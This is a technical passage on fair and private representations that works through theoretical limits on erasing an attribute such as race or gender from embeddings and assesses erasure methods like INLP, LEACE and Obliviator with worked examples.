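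The proof divides each group into four types according to the two labels. Recipients can compute Y₂ from Z, so among people with the same Y₁, both groups must have the same proportion of positive Y₂. The same condition holds with the labels swapped. Together, these conditions mean that each type is equally common in both groups, so the base rates must be equal too. The theorem as stated overlooks one trivial exception, in which the second label is always the opposite of the first. Sharing one label then reveals the other and nothing more, even if the base rates differ.

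A hospital could face this problem if it wanted its embeddings to reveal two diagnoses, but no more about whether a patient has a chest tube than each diagnosis reveals by itself. It could instead aim to hide the tubes among patients who have the same two diagnoses, which it can do by releasing only the diagnoses. But it would then have to accept whatever the diagnoses reveal in combination, and the coin-toss example shows that two diagnoses together can reveal exactly who has a tube. Limiting leakage about all attributes at once is harder, and a later section covers it.

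*Fair Representation* (2021) proves that a representation can approximately satisfy seven measures of group fairness even when the downstream task is unknown. It can satisfy them exactly only when the groups have equal base rates.

### Guarantees for other populations

Independence also depends on the population. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any representation that isn't constant, there is a population in which some classifier built on that representation treats the two groups almost as differently as possible.

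Suppose a representation is a single bit that equals 1 for half of each group, so it is independent of S. Now suppose the only applicants for a job are members of group 1 whose bit is 1 and members of group 0 whose bit is 0. The bit then identifies every applicant's group. The same construction works for any representation that takes at least two values, as long as both groups contain people to choose from.

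One illustration in the paper is less convincing. It contrasts a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants from those groups. Changing the group sizes doesn't break independence, which only requires the representation to have the same distribution in each group. Independence breaks when the applicants differ from the rest of their group in ways that affect the representation, which is fairly common with loans and university places.

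Lechner and colleagues call the search for a generally fair representation "basically a futile effort". That is a reasonable response to claims that one representation will work for every task and population. They explain that it doesn't contradict earlier successes, because the designers of those representations had data from the population in question and, when the fairness criterion depended on the label, the task labels too.

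The theorem allows the new population to be as different as possible, and a smaller change does less damage. Suppose each group's distribution of inputs changes by at most ε in total variation distance. By the data processing inequality, each group's distribution of representations also changes by at most ε, and the triangle inequality then gives

new advantage ≤ old advantage + 2ε.

If the advantage was 0.05 and each group's distribution changes by ε = 0.1, the new advantage is at most 0.25. But to use this guarantee, the data holder needs a reliable upper limit on ε, which is hard to justify for a population it has never sampled.

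## How much of the input can be kept once the attribute is removed?

The bounds in the previous section concern accuracy on tasks that the data holder knows in advance. A hospital that publishes embeddings may not know what other researchers will want to predict. In that case, it can hide the attribute S while keeping as much information as possible about the whole input X. The usual measure is I(Z; X), the number of bits that the representation Z reveals about the input.

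### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, turned this into an optimisation problem. The data holder chooses a number u and, among all encoders that keep at least u bits about X, looks for the one that leaks least about S. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, studied the least possible leakage as a function of u:

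G(u) = min I(Z; S) over all encoders with I(Z; X) ≥ u.

A constant representation gives G(0) = 0. Keeping all H(X) bits means that Z determines X, so the leakage is I(X; S). G is convex, so each extra bit kept leaks at least as much as the one before.

Makhdoumi and colleagues justify measuring leakage in bits by proving that low mutual information limits how much any attacker can gain. If the attacker's loss lies between −L and L, seeing Z lowers the average loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(Z; S), where I(Z; S) is in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). The limit is loose. In the running example, the task label leaks 0.029 bits, so the formula allows an accuracy gain of up to 40 percentage points, but the actual gain is 10.

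G(u) is difficult to calculate because the set of permitted encoders is not convex: a mixture of two encoders that each keep u bits may keep fewer. An optimiser can therefore stop at a local optimum. Makhdoumi and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm that starts with Z = X and repeatedly merges two codes, each time choosing the pair that reduces leakage most while still keeping u bits. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best encoder, and it produces only deterministic encoders, while several examples below need randomised ones.

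### The ceiling for perfect removal

The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split what Z reveals about X and S together:

I(Z; X) + I(Z; S | X) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; X | S).

The second term is zero under the assumption S–X–Z, and the last term is at most H(X | S), the uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who knows the group. So

I(Z; X) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(X | S).

If the representation is independent of the attribute S, it can keep at most H(X | S) bits of information about the input X. An encoder that keeps u bits about X must leak at least u − H(X | S) bits about S.

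Calmon and colleagues pair this with an upper bound. A data holder can always share the full record for a random fraction u/H(X) of people and a blank for everyone else, which keeps u bits and leaks the same fraction of I(X; S). The funnel therefore lies between two lines:

max(0, u − H(X | S)) ≤ G(u) ≤ u · I(X; S)/H(X).

Suppose X consists of the attribute S and two other bits, B₁ and B₂, all independent and fair. Then H(X) = 3 and H(X | S) = 2. Sharing only B₁ and B₂ keeps two bits and leaks nothing about S. Keeping 2.5 bits leaks at least half a bit, and an encoder can achieve this minimum by also sharing S for a random half of people. An attacker then learns S for those people and nothing about S for the rest, which gives an advantage of 0.5. Blanking a random sixth of the records and sharing the rest in full also keeps 2.5 bits, but it leaks 0.83 bits about S.

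Calmon and colleagues also describe the opposite extreme, in which the input is a function of the attribute. For example, the attribute might be a person's exact age and the input only their age band. H(X | S) is then zero, so every bit kept about the input leaks one bit about the attribute.

The lower line can greatly overstate how much of the input can be kept. If X is just the task label in the running example, the ceiling H(X | S) is 0.971 bits. But the first section showed that a representation computed from this label alone is independent of the group only if it ignores the label, so perfect removal keeps nothing. The true funnel here coincides with the upper line, and every bit kept leaks 0.029 bits about the group.

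### When perfect removal can keep anything at all

Z is independent of a binary attribute when group 1 makes up the same share of the people assigned each code as it does of the whole population. If X has only two values, and group 1 is more common among people with the first, any code assigned at different rates to the two values changes this share. With three or more values, the encoder can keep the share constant by assigning the same code to values where group 1 is overrepresented and values where it is underrepresented.

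*On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) gives an example with four inputs, where group 1 makes up 46.25% of the population.

| Input | Share of the population | Share of these people in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |

In this example, 30% of people with input 1 and 80% of people with input 2 are in group 1. If 67.5% of the people with a certain code have input 1 and the rest have input 2, then 0.675 × 30% + 0.325 × 80% = 46.25% of them are in group 1. That is the same as the share in the whole population, so knowing the code doesn't help predict the group. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that a linear program finds the best set of such mixtures. The best set here has three codes, each mixing two inputs, and keeps just over 0.9 of the 1.75 bits in X. The upper limit, H(X | S), is 1.62 bits (the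 paper gives 1.3061, which doesn't match its own probabilities).

*Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) establishes exactly when an encoder can keep some information about the input without leaking any about an attribute with finitely many values. Each input has a list giving the probability of each attribute value among people with that input. The condition is that these lists are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. This always holds if the input has more possible values than the attribute. Photographs and embeddings have far more possible values than race or sex, so in principle an encoder can nearly always remove the attribute perfectly and still keep something, though perhaps very little.

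The counting argument also fails when the attribute is continuous. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if X and S are correlated and jointly Gaussian, an encoder given only X can keep nothing. An encoder that is also given S can subtract the part of X that S predicts and keep the remainder, which is independent of S.

### Principal inertia components

Calmon and colleagues express the same condition through correlations. They assign a numerical score f(X) to each input and a score g(S) to each attribute value, both with mean 0 and variance 1, chosen to make the correlation between them as large as possible. The square of this correlation is the first principal inertia component. Each later component is the largest squared correlation between scores that are uncorrelated with the earlier scores. The number of components is one less than the number of values of X or S, whichever has fewer. The running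 example has one component, equal to 0.2² = 0.04.

If X has no more values than S, perfect removal can keep something exactly when the smallest component is zero. If X has more values, it always can. In both cases, there is a score f(X) that varies between inputs but has the same average, zero, in every group. The encoder can use this score to set the probability of a single random bit:

Pr(Z = 1 | X = x) = ½ + ε f(x),

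where ε is small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. Averaging over the people in any group gives ½, so Z is independent of S, but it still depends on X.

In an earlier example, the input X was always 0 in group 0 and was −1 or +1 with equal probability in group 1. The groups had equal averages, but anyone could tell them apart. Suppose the encoder instead releases a single bit that is 1 with probability (1 + x)/2, where x is the person's input. The bit shows the sign of x for members of group 1 and is a coin toss for members of group 0, so half of each group gets a 1. Because the output is a single bit, equal averages now block every predictor of the group, not just linear ones. With groups of equal size, the output keeps half a bit of information about X, which is exactly the ceiling. As with the randomised predictions in the previous section, the encoder must toss the coin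 only once per person.

This example also contradicts a footnote in Calmon and colleagues' paper. The footnote implies that if the attribute S is binary, perfectly removing it leaves nothing useful unless X and S are independent, but that is true only if X is also binary.

When removing the attribute completely would leave none of the input, the smallest component limits how bad the trade-off must be. Calmon and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable ratio of bits leaked to bits kept is no larger than this component. If the encoder processes n independent people together, the component is raised to the nth power, so a component of 0.04 falls to 0.000064 with three people.

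### How an encoder can reach the ceiling

The derivation of the ceiling also shows that a representation can reach it only if someone who knows both the representation and the person's group can reconstruct the input exactly, so that H(X | Z, S) = 0.

If no input occurs in more than one group, a randomised encoder can always hide the group, S, while letting anyone who knows S recover the input. With two groups, the encoder outputs a pair of records, the first from group 0 and the second from group 1. One is the person's own record, and the other is a decoy drawn at random from the other group's distribution. The pair has the same distribution whichever group the person belongs to, so it reveals nothing about S, but anyone who knows S can tell which record is real.

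The decoy may also depend on the real record. The encoder can use any coupling, meaning any joint distribution of pairs in which the first record follows group 0's distribution and the second follows group 1's. The coupling with the lowest entropy is called the minimum entropy coupling. Shkel and Yadav (2023) explain in *Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings and Functional Representations* that finding this coupling is equivalent to finding the lowest-entropy Z that is independent of S and determines X once S is known. Lower entropy means shorter codes and less added randomness. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but a greedy method that repeatedly matches the largest remaining probabilities comes within 1.44 bits of it for any number of groups.

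For example, if group 0 has inputs a and b with probability 0.5 each, and group 1 has inputs c and d with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the greedy method produces three codes.

| Code | Group 0 record | Group 1 record | Probability in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | 0.5 |
| 2 | b | c | 0.25 |
| 3 | b | d | 0.25 |

Someone with input b gets code 2 or 3 with equal probability. Someone with input c gets code 1 two thirds of the time and code 2 otherwise. If the groups are equal in size, the codes keep 0.91 bits, which is the upper limit.

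When some inputs occur in several groups, an encoder that sees only X cannot always reach the ceiling. For a binary attribute, Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026) prove in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* that it can do so if and only if every input that occurs in both groups is equally common in both. With three or more groups, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, and deciding whether the ceiling is reachable is NP-complete.

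Coban and colleagues also work out what an encoder can keep about X if it sees a binary attribute as well as the input. Their formula uses the inference advantage of X itself:

max I(Z; X) = H(X) − Adv(X) · H(S).

In the running example, this gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits, compared with zero for an encoder given only the label. The three shared codes in the previous section achieve this maximum. In Rassouli and Gündüz's example, giving the encoder the attribute raises the maximum from just over 0.9 bits to 1.39, still below the ceiling of 1.62. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) considers what an encoder can keep if it may leak a limited amount of information about the attribute.

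### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) applies the funnel with embeddings from existing models as X. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that X and Z take finitely many values, that each input occurs in only one group, and that there are more inputs than groups.

The simplest case is when every group has the same set of input probabilities, though they may belong to different inputs in each group. The erasure function then matches each input in one group with an equally likely input in every other group and gives matched inputs the same code. Each code has the same probability in every group, and the group and code together identify the input, so this deterministic function reaches the ceiling.

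If the distributions differ in other ways, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues choose one distribution for the codes and use the greedy method to couple each group's inputs with it. They take the code distribution from one of the groups or search for a better one with Bayesian optimisation, which tries a few candidates and uses the results to choose the next. For two distributions, the greedy coupling is within 0.53 bits of the minimum.

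When the groups' inputs are disjoint, a randomised encoder can always reach the ceiling, as the decoy argument shows. They state that no function can reach it in this case, but that is true only of deterministic functions, and their own method is randomised. In the example with inputs a to d, the codes keep 0.66 bits if given group 0's distribution and 0.56 bits if given group 1's, while the three codes in the table keep 0.91 bits.

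Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with two groups, drawing 10,000 three-dimensional points per group from a finite set. They compared it with five earlier methods, training classifiers on the erased points to estimate leakage and usefulness. Their functions had zero leakage whether or not the groups' distributions matched, but reached the ceiling only when they did. Earlier linear methods kept much of the information but leaked a lot about the group, while two nonlinear methods hid the group well but lost most of the other information.

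They then removed gender from GloVe word vectors, and religion from 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments. The comments concerned five named religions and a sixth category for others. The paper calls these GPT-4 embeddings, but they come from text-embedding-3-large, a separate OpenAI model. In both tests, their method leaked much less about the removed attribute than earlier methods did. It was about as useful as the nonlinear methods, measured by how well a neural network could reconstruct the original embedding. Toxicity predictions also depended less on religion, though their error rose slightly.

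A proof supports the synthetic results, but the leakage measured on the real embeddings depends on a neural network classifier with a software library's default settings. A stronger attacker might find more leakage.

### What the encoder has to know

When groups share no inputs, the input X fully determines the attribute S. The erasure function treats each group differently, so the data holder must know a person's group before hiding it. A data holder who has recorded everyone's attribute can look it up, but needs a classifier for new people whose attribute isn't recorded.

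Suppose the classifier is wrong for a fraction e₁ of group 1 and e₀ of group 0. Each group's distribution of codes then differs from the intended one by at most that fraction in total variation distance, and the triangle inequality gives

Adv(Z) ≤ e₀ + e₁.

An error rate of 5% in each group allows an advantage of up to 0.1. On Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, the model trained directly to predict race was wrong 16.1% of the time. If the eraser used that model, the guarantee would allow an advantage of 0.32, more than the 0.29 their attacker achieved without censoring.

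The method also needs each group's distribution, which nobody knows for real embeddings. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues estimate it with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each sample. This works poorly in thousands of dimensions, where samples are far apart. They suggest that poor estimates may explain a slight loss of usefulness on the word vectors. Poor estimates can also cause leakage, as can a change of population, and a data holder has no practical way to measure the errors in 3,072 dimensions.

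Treating the sample as the finite set of inputs doesn't solve this. If all 10,000 embeddings in each group are different, each has probability 1/10,000, so any one-to-one matching between the groups counts as perfect erasure and keeps 13.3 bits. But the matching assigns no code to a new person, and neither the erasure nor the 13.3 bits can be assumed to hold for the population.

### Why bits kept are not the same as usefulness

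In the three-bit example, the obvious encoder shares B₁ and B₂. Another encoder shares them unchanged for group 0 and flips both for group 1. Both encoders hide S perfectly. Both also keep two bits about X, because anyone who knew the group could undo the flip. But a recipient who tries to predict B₁ without knowing the group makes no errors with the first encoder and is wrong half the time with the second.

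Both are valid perfect erasure functions, since Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues allow any matching between equally likely inputs. A useful matching would pair records that are similar in ways that matter to recipients, which again requires some idea of their tasks. The base-rate bound still applies to any label associated with S, however many bits an encoder keeps.

Information that an encoder keeps can also be hard to extract, as with the censored representations earlier. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note that mutual information doesn't reflect this difficulty, because it stays the same under any reversible transformation of Z. They train a conditional autoencoder to aim for the same ceiling.

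The best encoder also depends on how the recipient measures errors. In the example with four inputs, Rassouli and Gündüz look for the encoder that lets a recipient estimate the input's number, from 1 to 4, with the lowest average squared error. That encoder keeps 0.85 bits and has an error of 0.241, compared with 0.325 for the encoder that keeps the most bits.

For continuous data, the number of bits kept can be a meaningless measure. In another of Rassouli and Gündüz's examples, X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 in one group, and anywhere between 0 and 2 in the other. An encoder can hide the group by dropping the digit before the decimal point and sharing the digits after it, which have the same distribution in both groups. Each digit shared adds about 3.3 bits, so the encoder can keep any number of bits with no leakage, even if the later digits are useless.

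## Can an attribute be erased from the embeddings of an existing model?

Data holders often start with embeddings from a model that someone else trained and that they cannot retrain. Concept erasure leaves the model unchanged and passes each embedding through a function, the eraser, before release. The embedding is then the input X, the eraser is the encoder, and the erased embedding is the representation Z, so the earlier limits still apply. In particular, if Z is independent of the attribute S, it can keep at most H(X | S) bits of information about X. Most erasers use no task label and are instead designed to change the embedding as little as possible.

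### Projecting out directions

A linear classifier for a binary attribute computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and compares it with a threshold. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove what the classifier relies on by subtracting the part of each embedding that lies along w:

x ← x − (w·x / w·w) w.

Every embedding now has a score of zero, so this classifier can no longer predict the attribute. A newly trained one often still can, because several directions can each carry part of the attribute. The method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore repeatedly trains a new classifier on the projected embeddings and projects again. Each round removes one dimension if the attribute is binary.

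Many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, although INLP did better on one test of biased word associations.

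R-LACE chooses all the directions at once. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor of the attribute and a linear transformation of constrained rank. In symbols, the method looks for

max over P, min over w and b, of L_S(w·PX + b),

where P is a projection that removes at most k directions. Without that limit, P could simply remove the whole embedding. This is adversarial training with a linear eraser and a linear adversary.

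### Equal averages and the LEACE formula

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed that neither the rounds nor the game is necessary. It proved, as stated in the first section, that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same for every group.

One direction of the proof uses convexity. If the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss within a group is at least its loss on the group's average representation. If all groups have the same average representation, always predicting the output for that average does at least as well as the linear predictor.

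To prove the converse, let p be group 1's share of the population and δ = μ₁ − μ₀ the difference between the groups' averages. At the best constant prediction, where the weights w are zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)δ. If δ isn't zero, a small weight along δ lowers the loss, so the representation isn't guarded.

An eraser therefore only has to remove δ. Many linear functions do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance:

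r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embedding so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the direction Wδ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a binary attribute and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction is 1 larger at μ₁ than at μ₀, so the eraser subtracts one more δ from group 1's average than from group 0's, making the two averages equal.

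Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the groups' averages differ only in the first number. Projecting straight along δ sets the first number to its overall average, for a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second number, for a mean squared change of 0.36. A recipient who trains a new linear model without regularisation gets the same predictions either way, because both erasers remove the same direction, a point that He and colleagues make about LEACE and another eraser. The smaller change matters more when an existing model must keep using the embedding.

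Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from language models. They fitted an eraser to each layer in turn, because erasing at one layer changes the inputs to later layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a similar method that ignores correlations between the numbers in the embeddings. Loss stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions.

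Another test of LEACE used BERT embeddings of short biographies, from a dataset that records each person's gender and profession. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. R-LACE brought accuracy close to chance but took about a hundred times longer, and INLP did not reduce it to chance with a small change to the embeddings.

Erasing gender from the embeddings lowered the existing profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and it shrank the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates in a profession from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement. Erasure makes the average embeddings of men and women equal over the whole population, but not necessarily within each profession,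 and a retrained classifier can use the differences that remain.

The averages are exactly equal only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, He and colleagues find that the squared distance between the averages, after whitening, is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of people in the fitting sample. Fitting the eraser on ten times as many people therefore reduces the squared distance about tenfold.

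### What a linearly guarded representation still reveals

In the first section's example, Z is −1 or +1 with equal probability in group 1 and always 0 in group 0. Z is linearly guarded, but applying a threshold or taking the absolute value still reveals people's groups. Calculating a logistic classifier's loss shows why the guarantee doesn't rule out thresholding.

Suppose the groups are equal in size. A logistic classifier gives group 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(b + wz)). With w = b = 0, it always outputs 50%, and its loss is 1 bit. By the convexity argument, no other weights give a lower loss. For instance, the loss rises to 1.31 bits with w = 2 and b = 0.

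With w = 2 and b = −1, the classifier predicts group 1 whenever Z exceeds 0.5, so it is right about everyone in group 0 and half of group 1, an accuracy of 75%. Its loss is 1.44 bits, higher than the constant classifier's, because it gives people at −1 less than a 5% probability of belonging to their true group. Ordinary training would not produce these weights, but an attacker can find the same rule by trying different thresholds and counting errors. The guarantee doesn't cover this search because the number of errors is not a convex loss.

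Every linear classifier on a guarded representation gives the groups the same average score, but its decisions can still differ between them. The threshold rule above assigns "group 1" to half of one group and to nobody in the other. Belrose and colleagues write that every such classifier shows statistical parity, meaning that it treats the groups alike on average, but this is true only of its scores.

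Rankings can leak the attribute too, as He and colleagues point out. If Z were instead −1 for two thirds of group 1 and +2 for the rest, the group's average would still be zero. But an attacker who ranked people by −Z would place a random member of group 1 above a random member of group 0 two thirds of the time.

Linear guardedness therefore protects against a recipient who fits a linear model by minimising a convex loss and uses its scores directly, but it doesn't limit the inference advantage.

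### Why a classifier is a poor guide to what to remove

INLP has a further problem, even compared with other linear methods, because it removes whatever a classifier trained to find the concept relies on. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier will usually rely on other features as well, so this does not cleanly remove the concept. They prove this for a favourable case, in which the concept and the task are encoded in separate numbers, and the concept's numbers are enough to predict it perfectly.

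For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, g for gender and m for profession. The sign of m gives the profession, and the four combinations of gender and profession are equally common.

| Group | g | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −3 | 1 |

The sign of g identifies the group without error, and m is independent of the group, so the ideal eraser would drop g and keep m.

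Logistic regression trained for long enough on separable data approaches the largest-margin classifier, whose boundary is farthest from the nearest person. A boundary based on g alone is 1 away from the people in the first and third rows. A boundary based on g + m is 1.41 away from everyone, so training moves towards it, even though it is no more accurate. INLP then removes the direction of g + m and leaves only g − m, which is 0 for the people in the first and third rows, 4 for those in the second and −4 for those in the fourth.

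After one round, an attacker can still identify the group of half the people, and a recipient can no longer tell the profession of the other half. A profession classifier that used only m also becomes unfair, because its remaining nonzero scores are negative for group 1 and positive for group 0. The next round removes g − m and leaves nothing.

Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the task's features separate the groups among the people nearest the boundary, tilting the boundary slightly towards those features always increases the margin. They also prove that, in adversarial training, an encoder that keeps some of the concept can give the task classifier a larger margin than one that removes it. On four datasets, INLP removed more of the task's features as the correlation between task and concept grew, until the task classifier did no better than chance.

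LEACE, published a year later, avoids this failure because it uses group averages instead of a classifier. In the example, these averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so δ involves only g. The formula turns (g, m) into (−m, m), which hides the group from every predictor and keeps the profession intact.

How far the criticism applies depends on the goal. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only the features that would change if the concept itself changed, and to keep task features that are merely correlated with it. Someone hiding an attribute from attackers can't keep all of those correlated features, because an attacker can infer the attribute from them. For example, if more members of group 1 had a positive m, δ would include m, and LEACE would also remove some information about the profession.

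### Why linear erasure in a kernel space is not enough

One way to block nonlinear attackers is to apply a nonlinear map φ to the embeddings and then erase the attribute linearly. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs by giving the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) without computing φ itself. This makes the method practical even when φ(x) has very many dimensions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes several earlier methods of this type.

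If φ(x) = (x, x²) in the example with −1, 0 and +1, the groups' averages become (0, 1) and (0, 0), so LEACE replaces the second number with its overall average and outputs (x, ½). This makes the averages equal, but an attacker can still recover x² by squaring the first number.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that such methods protect only against linear attackers in that one feature space. An attacker would apply the nonlinear map φ to the eraser's output Z, so the groups need equal averages of φ(Z), not of an edited version of φ(X), where X is the original embedding. Because φ(Z) depends on the eraser in a complicated way, no formula like LEACE's gives the best solution.

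### Measuring dependence with HSIC

If the kernel is "characteristic", as the common Gaussian kernel is, equal averages of φ(Z) in all groups imply that Z is independent of S. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) turns this into a number. It is the sum of the squared covariances between the features of Z and the features of S, and for a sample of n people a standard estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n².

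K holds the similarity of every pair of representations, and L holds the similarity of every pair of attribute values. The matrix H subtracts averages. The result is large when people with similar representations tend to have similar attribute values.

For two equal groups, with an attribute similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, HSIC is one eighth of the squared distance between the groups' averages of φ(Z). In the example with −1, 0 and +1, take the Gaussian kernel exp(−(z − z′)²/2). The average similarity is 0.568 within group 1, 1 within group 0 and 0.607 between them, so

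HSIC = (0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607)/8 ≈ 0.044.

A linear kernel, k(z, z′) = zz′, gives zero, because it only compares the averages of Z.

HSIC is less reliable as a measure of how much leaks. In this example, multiplying Z by 0.1 reduces HSIC nearly 5,000-fold, to about 0.000009, even though the absolute value of Z still identifies everyone. An encoder could therefore lower HSIC just by shrinking its output, so researchers rescale the representations before computing HSIC and adjust the kernel's width to the typical distance between them.

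### Obliviator's two steps

Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, transforms the embeddings gradually. X is the original embedding, and Xᵢ is the version at the start of iteration i.

1. A small neural network turns Xᵢ into Zᵢ. Training minimises HSIC(Zᵢ, S) minus weighted values of HSIC(Zᵢ, X) and HSIC(Zᵢ, Xᵢ). This reduces dependence on the attribute while preserving dependence on the embeddings. If task labels are available, the supervised version also subtracts a weighted HSIC(Zᵢ, Y).
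2. The next step looks for functions of Zᵢ that have zero covariance with the attribute and depend as strongly as possible on X, Xᵢ and, in the supervised version, Y. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly. The values of the best functions become Xᵢ₊₁.

The iterations continue until attackers do little better than always guessing the larger group. For each erased representation, Akbari and colleagues trained ten attackers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and reported the accuracy of the best one.

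Using several kinds of attacker proved important. In one test, the researchers trained a single large network on the first step's objective, without the iterations. Neural network attackers predicted the attribute no better than chance, but a support vector machine reached about 80%. When the researchers applied the second step to the representation before attacking it, the neural networks also reached about 80%, which showed that the attribute had been present in a form that was hard for them to learn.

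With the full procedure, the attackers' accuracy fell close to chance on BERT embeddings of biographies and tweets. The best earlier method left their accuracy 8 to 12 points above chance on embeddings from the original BERT model and 12 to 14 points above chance for a version fine-tuned for the task. The last part of the erasure was the slowest. On biography embeddings from the fine-tuned model, the supervised version took about 5,900 seconds to reduce accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to chance (53.7%), and the drop from 63% to chance took about 5,600 of those seconds.

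Akbari and colleagues measured how much task accuracy fell during erasure. In the table below, the task is to predict the sentiment of tweets from DeepMoji embeddings, and the erasure method is the version of Obliviator without task labels. The erased attribute is race, inferred from dialect. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated, and each column shows one level. In the 80% column, African-American English makes up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

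| Attacker's accuracy on race | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Hiding race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than a point with no overlap, but by almost 15 points with an 80% overlap. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to skewed samples, which bias the estimate of HSIC. The base-rate bound may be a simpler explanation. If the two sentiments are equally common, the 80% column has a base-rate gap of 0.6, so no eraser can make Z independent of race in that sample without discarding information about sentiment.

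### A conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues use a simpler objective. An encoder e turns the embedding X into a code Z of 512 numbers, and a decoder d reconstructs X from the code and the attribute together. Training minimises

average of ‖X − d(Z, S)‖² + λ HSIC(Z, S).

As in Moyer and colleagues' method, the decoder receives the attribute separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Unlike theirs, this objective directly penalises dependence on the attribute.

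Simai and colleagues also criticise Obliviator for using HSIC to measure what a representation keeps. Rescaling Z changes HSIC(X, Z) but not the information in Z, so a high value doesn't mean that Z keeps much information about X. Reconstruction error is a better guide because the decoder can undo a change of scale.

Their theorem describes what happens if training succeeds perfectly. Suppose X is a one-to-one function of the attribute S and some other content U, and that U is independent of S. If the decoder reconstructs X without error and Z is independent of S, then

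I(Z; X) = H(X | S) = H(U).

The code then contains no information about the attribute. It also reaches the ceiling from the previous section, because the code and the attribute together determine X.

### Is the remaining content independent of the attribute?

The assumption about U determines whether any encoder can satisfy both conditions, but I(Z; X) = H(X | S) holds without it. With finitely many inputs and no added noise, an encoder can satisfy both only if every group has the same set of input probabilities, as in the simplest case of perfect erasure in the previous section.

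For continuous data, a suitable U often exists but may not give recipients what they need. Suppose a record contains a person's height and sex, and the encoder outputs their height percentile among people of the same sex. The percentile is independent of sex, and the two together give the height exactly, so the code satisfies the theorem. But a recipient can no longer reliably tell who is taller than 175 cm. Similarly, if men and women in a set of biographies have different professions, no U can be independent of gender and still determine everyone's profession.

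Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, and they tested what happens without it on artificial data. U consists of three independent, normally distributed numbers. The attribute has four equally common values, set by the quartile of

α × (first number of U) + √(1 − α²) × noise.

At α = 0 the attribute is independent of U, and at α = 1 it is the quartile of the first number. For each of nine values of α, they trained an autoencoder on 6,000 examples, then trained new networks to predict the attribute and U from the autoencoder's code.

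For every α, attackers stayed at about 25% accuracy, which is chance, and the other two numbers in U were almost perfectly predictable. Predictions of the first number got steadily worse as α increased, though much of the information remained up to about α = 0.5.

This loss is unavoidable because the attribute accounts for 0.86α² of the variance of the first number, and a code independent of the attribute can't explain any of that part. Such a code can explain at most 79% of the variance at α = 0.5 and 14% at α = 1. The unavoidable loss grows with the square of α, so it is small when the dependence is weak. The simulation is a fairly easy case, since two of the three numbers never depend on the attribute and a recipient interested only in those loses nothing.

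### What finite training achieves

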